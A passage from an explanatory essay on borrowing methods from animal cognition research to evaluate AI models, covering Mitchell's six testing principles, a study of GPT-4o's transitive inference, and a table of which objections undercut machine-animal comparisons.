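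Testing twenty robots would give only a rough estimate, however. If the correlation between test scores and performance were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the test could predict performance very well or barely at all. Many robots also run on versions of the same few models, which makes 20 of them less informative than 20 unrelated ones.

Until researchers have this kind of evidence about a particular job, a company would learn more from trying a robot in its own warehouse than from animal tests. The tests would be more useful after the trial, for finding out why the robot kept losing packages. If it lost only packages that had gone out of view, better memory might help, but if it also lost packages in plain sight, the cause would be something other than memory.

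### Two proposals for better tests

Mitchell's lecture proposed six principles for testing machines:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in them.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations.
3. Vary the test to see whether the ability carries over.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
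6. Study the errors, and publish results that go against your hypothesis.

Most of these are familiar from animal research, but the fourth is easier to apply to a language model because it can describe what it did. Mitchell's group gave three models simple visual puzzles that involve finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, and asked for both the rule and the final grid. When the grid was right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, while the models gave a correct rule about 70% of the time. The models' other rules were wrong or relied on unintended features, such as the code numbers that stood for the colours. Scoring only the grids would therefore have overstated the models' abstract reasoning ability.

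A model's description of its method may be inaccurate. Mitchell's group found that the stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, whether or not the grids were correct. This makes it more likely that the models used those rules, but a model could also have produced a grid some other way and then found a rule to fit it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell was still arguing in August 2026 that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

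*Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles that overlap heavily with Mitchell's and tries them out on transitive inference, the ability to work out that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Researchers have tested this ability in many animals, including rats and wasps.

The subject was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first experiment, the prompt compared neighbouring items in a chain, and the model had to compare items from different places in the chain. The second experiment used seven words in a fixed order. The model saw two words at a time and had to choose one, and the only feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". The earlier word in each neighbouring pair was always correct. After ten trials with each of the six neighbouring pairs, the model had to choose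 between words it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth. The table gives the results from the version of the paper that Rane and colleagues submitted for review.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Short problem with letters | 100% |
| Animal names, from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names in reverse, so that small animals are "bigger" | 78% |
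| Words learned from feedback alone | 40% |

GPT-4o scored perfectly in the first row, but its drop to 78% suggests that it relied partly on knowing how big the animals really are. In the last task it learned the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials, but did about as well as guessing on new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences, which the first row alone would not have shown.

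The first four rows are good evidence that GPT-4o's performance depended on the wording, but the last is harder to interpret. Nothing in the feedback implied that the seven words formed a single order, and pairwise results don't always form one. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. GPT-4o may have been able to reason about an order but not have assumed that there was one. A simple check would be to tell the model that the words have a fixed ranking and change nothing else. The model would still have to work out the ranking from the pairs.

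Animals often pass this kind of test without any such hint, but they may not be reasoning either. The second and sixth words were each correct in half of their training trials, so counting rewards wouldn't favour either. But the second word kept appearing beside the first, which was always correct, and an animal might come to prefer the second for that reason. Allen (2006) notes that researchers have refined associative explanations like this for a simple five-item version, and that it is unclear whether they would work for monkeys ranking scores of group members. A pigeon that passes where GPT-4o fails may therefore be better at forming associations rather than at logic.

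### Which objections defeat a comparison

How much damage an objection does depends on what the researcher is claiming. The table uses hidden food as an example.

| Claim | What would defeat it | What would only limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds hidden food | The agent could see the food, or its software gave the location away | The agent uses an unusual method |
| The agent has object permanence | A simple rule would pass the same tasks | Researchers have tested it in only one arena |
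| The agent does as well as crows | The agent had easier conditions, or the crow results don't hold up | The study included only a few crows |
| The agent does it in the same way as crows | The two make different errors under matched conditions | Researchers have compared only a few kinds of error |
| The agent will do well at a job | Its scores don't predict its work | The prediction holds for only one kind of job |

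Most objections apply to claims in the lower rows. One objection, for example, is that machines and animals share no evolutionary history. This matters a great deal for the claim that an agent works like a crow, but hardly at all for the claim that it finds the food.

A comparison made under unequal conditions can still be valid if the conditions favoured the side that did worse. The chicks' advantage over agents with pretrained vision networks stands, because the agents had more visual experience. But in CheeseBench the scoring rule favoured the models, so their lead over the rodents may not be real.
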